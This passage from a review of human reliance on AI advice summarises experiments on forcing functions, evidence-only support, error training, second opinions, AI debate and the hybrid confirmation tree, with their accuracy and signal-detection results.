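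When the AI produces a long document, the forcing function can be a question about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit, yet people thought it was the more helpful of the two, a mismatch between preference and effect that also appeared with the formats for reasoning traces.

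People can also use AI advice well without any forcing. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (HHAI 2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles, with the AI's advice on the screen from the start. Participants became more accurate with each of three AI systems, including one that was less accurate than they were alone. Their scores came close to what they would have been if a photograph counted as correct whenever either the person alone or the AI was right.

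That score is a looser limit than it sounds, because the AI shaded every category it rated as likely. Someone who had narrowed a blurry shape down to a cat or a dog could use the shading to choose between them, even if the AI ranked bear first. The conditions were also unusually good: everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, and participants rated their confidence each time and received outcome feedback on all 256 photographs. Forcing may matter most to people who lack these advantages.

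### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Miller proposed that AI systems should help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. A loan officer who suspects that an applicant will default could ask for the evidence for and against that hypothesis, then do the same for the hypothesis that the applicant will repay. Because the system makes no recommendation, the officer has to judge only the applicant, and not the system as well.

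Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. The theme could be one that misleading words in the puzzle only seemed to suggest. Participants completed ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 generated the AI's output, which was 70% accurate. The table shows how each form of support changed *c* compared with no AI.

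| Support | Change in *c* |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

*d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did overall accuracy. It improved with practice in every group, most among people who had no recommendation. They also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowledge of the task predicted a higher *d′* but had no effect on *c*, so more knowledgeable participants were no better protected from the shift.

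Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because recommendations changed the kind of mistakes people made while accuracy stayed the same. A "hit" in their experiment is a theme that the participant correctly says is present, so a lower *c* means that people needed less evidence to say yes, whatever the AI had advised, which is different from a tendency to accept its advice. Needing less evidence could be a serious problem in forensic work, where saying yes may mean accusing an innocent person, but it is less clear that the shift was harmful in the experiment. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes (baseline *c* = 1.16), and recommendations moved them towards neutral.

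The evidence that leaving out the recommendation avoids the shift is also weaker than it looks in the table. The estimates of −0.19 and −0.09 each have a standard error of 0.06, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The contrast with explained recommendations is much clearer. Adding an explanation lowered the threshold most, without making people better at the task.

An experiment with doctors gives a reason to keep the recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In records of 6,928 patients, following the AI's recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the original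 doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases. The experiment used six complex cases, and five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
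| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers expected that less prescriptive advice would protect physicians from the AI's mistakes, but physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown what to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without AI, so the result is stronger evidence against less prescriptive advice than for a single recommendation.

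Physicians who saw one recommendation adopted it about as often when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they were more likely to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with less fluid, and these choices were often optimal. A measure that records only acceptance or rejection would miss this and suggest that the physicians were bad at telling good recommendations from poor ones. The benefit may depend on the cases, since small adjustments help only when the best treatment is close to the recommended one. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

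This was only a partial test of Miller's proposal, because the AI still supplied the lists of options and did not give the evidence for and against a physician's own hypothesis. The study did show that giving people more freedom can also give them more to work out. Some physicians were frustrated by conflicting options that the AI rated about equally.

### Training on the system's mistakes

A third approach is to show people how the system fails before they have to rely on it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first judged ten reviews using the AI's advice and the words it had highlighted. They then went through training in which they "debugged" the AI on eight reviews by correcting its highlights and deciding whether its verdict was right, and learned what they had missed. Afterwards,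 they judged ten more reviews.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

The training was meant to raise both RAIR and RSR, but both fell. People accepted less of the correct advice without rejecting more of the wrong advice. The averages convert to a *d′* of about 0.05 before training and −0.25 after, but neither figure is reliable because each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong verdicts. RAIR fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who saw the AI's worst cases first.

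The AI was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others, so the training made it look worse than it was. Participants already underrated it, estimating that it was right on about six reviews in ten when it was right on eight. But the training may not fully explain the decline. A comparison group judged the same eight reviews without any feedback, and the change in its results did not differ significantly from the change in the trained groups' results. The experiment took 51 minutes on average, so some participants may have been tired.

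Eight reviews can teach someone that the system makes mistakes, but little about which ones. Disclosing a system's limitations has the same weakness if the user cannot tell whether they apply to a particular case. Training users could work better when the system's errors follow a simple pattern, such as when a loan model misjudges people with short credit histories.

### Second opinions

A second adviser can reveal that a case is doubtful. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive while seeing an AI's verdict. In the first, 428 people judged 20 reviews, and most of them also saw another person's verdict. Depending on the group, this person agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

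Second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, leaving accuracy about the same. People did not follow the AI more when the other person agreed with it, but followed it much less when the other person disagreed. The researchers' statistical model makes it possible to estimate the effect for a typical participant whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion disagrees with the AI |
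|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 79% | 55% |
| *d′* | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| *c* | −0.98 | −0.29 |

Disagreement made people more sceptical but no better at working out which adviser was right. A second opinion can still be useful if the second adviser mainly disagrees when the AI is wrong. In these experiments the second adviser often disagreed when the AI was right, which Lu and colleagues identify as a main reason accuracy did not improve. Describing the second adviser as a person rather than another AI made little difference.

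The third experiment had 336 participants. Some groups could decide when to ask for a second opinion, and a control group never saw one. Among those who asked, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only if the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds up, people have some sense of when to doubt the AI, even if they don't act on it without help.

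More AI advisers can help up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. Unanimous advice led people to conform and over-rely, while a dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Splitting one AI's advice into parts has a similar effect. In the experiment on car prices, Mishra and colleagues compared four versions of the advice, with and without explanations and separate verdicts. Across these versions, each percentage-point rise in the share of correct advice people accepted came with a 0.88-point fall in the share of wrong advice they rejected. The fall would have been a full point if people had simply agreed with the AI more often.

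### AI systems that argue opposite sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that is right half the time.

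*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. GPT-4o cited sources, and participants could ask it questions.

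| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people with mainstream views, both methods corrected a little over 40% of wrong answers, but people abandoned 36% of their right answers with the single adviser, compared with 13% in debates. Debate therefore seems to have improved discrimination, since people changed their minds more selectively. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debates. For sceptics, the advantage of debate was smaller and not significant.

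Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because most AI systems in use are right more than half the time. Participants reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 70%, the same as with debate, and a more accurate adviser would lead to better results than debate. Debate is therefore most promising where nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or where the AI might argue for a wrong answer on purpose.

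In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it was about 50% after consultancy. Initial accuracy was low because the researchers had selected about half of the participants for their mistaken beliefs about the subject. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance.

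Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence brought it to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards added nothing.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Voting works best when people judge independently, and an AI can be one of the voters. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues tested on their ten datasets, a person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer, so nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI.

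Suppose the AI is right with probability *p* and each person with probability *q*, there are two possible answers, and all mistakes are independent. Then

accuracy = *qp* + *q*(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *q*)*pq*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them. In the third, only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two people, except that the second person has to judge a case only when the first person and the AI disagree. The tree overrules the AI only if both people disagree with the AI.

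If a system is 80% accurate and loan officers are right 70% of the time, then in 100 loan applications the first officer and the system are both right on 56, both wrong on 6, and disagree on the other 38. The table compares the tree with ordinary advice, assuming that people accept advice that contradicts them 34% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong, as they did in the ten datasets.

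| Applications decided correctly | Ordinary advice | Tree, independent mistakes | Tree, tiebreakers as in the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (56) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the system right (24) | 8.2 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Only the officer right (14) | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Total | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

The last column is lower because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too, so their mistakes are not independent in practice. In the datasets, when the AI was right in a disagreement, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, but when it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time. With these more realistic rates, the tree beats ordinary advice by about four applications in 100 but does no better than the system alone.

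Berger and colleagues found a similar gain. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). They simulated the tree by combining answers people had already given, so nobody made decisions with it. In practice, a first judge who knows someone else will settle disagreements might take less care, and a tiebreaker who knows a case is disputed might take more.

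The tree gains little from better discrimination. If siding with the AI counts as accepting its advice, the tiebreakers have a *d′* of about 0.48, hardly more than the 0.43 of people who received advice. The main change is in *c*, which falls from 0.63 to about −0.31. People are reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, and a tiebreaker has not committed to one. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, siding with it more often helped. Users who were more willing to accept advice could have gained much of the same benefit.

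The comparison with explanations is less one-sided than the headline result. The tree did better in 11 of 16 conditions with explanations, but in three of those 11 conditions people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, and in seven others the 95% interval for the difference included zero. In the remaining one, the first melanoma experiment, the tree beat AI advice with explanations by about three points. The tree did worse in three conditions, all with fake hotel reviews. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so people were poor tiebreakers for an AI that was right 87% of the time.

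A second person also costs money, and the tree needed one as a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Organisations could reserve their best people for this role, since a strong tiebreaker improves the result a great deal and a weak one can make the tree perform worse than ordinary advice. A fairer test would give the advice method a second person in some cases too.

The more serious drawback is that the tree lets more of the AI's mistakes through. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. With the AI right in 77% of cases, the tree does better overall if all mistakes matter equally. It would do worse if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong were more than about three times as serious as the others. And if the first person and the AI make the same mistake,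 nobody looks at the case again.

### Support adapted to the user

The 2020 agenda included the question of how explanations can suit each user's needs and capabilities. Several of these experiments took a first step towards an answer by comparing different kinds of people. Buçinca and colleagues compared people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing functions mainly benefit people who score high on this measure, and so could widen the gap between users.

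Their figures support this only in part. On meals that the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the first increase was significant, but the two increases differ by only about one and a half standard errors. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Ghosh and colleagues found that people's thinking style and experience with AI affected how likely they were to revise a judgement, but that overreliance depended mainly on which question they had to answer.

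Adapting support to people's skill may work better. The confirmation tree outperformed AI advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. An organisation could send novices' disagreements with the AI to a senior colleague and let experts settle their own. To do this, it would need a record of each person's accuracy without AI.

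A system can also adapt to the user's current state. Srinivasan's assistant reduced inappropriate reliance by giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. It could do this without helping users tell right recommendations from wrong ones, by making people who accept too much advice more sceptical and people who accept too little more willing. Both groups would become more accurate, and the benefit could be large for someone far from the best threshold for accepting advice.

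Researchers could test personalisation directly by giving some users the support that suits their skill or thinking style and assigning the same kinds of support to others at random. It is still unclear whether matching support to the person improves *d′* or only brings each person's readiness to accept advice closer to the right level.
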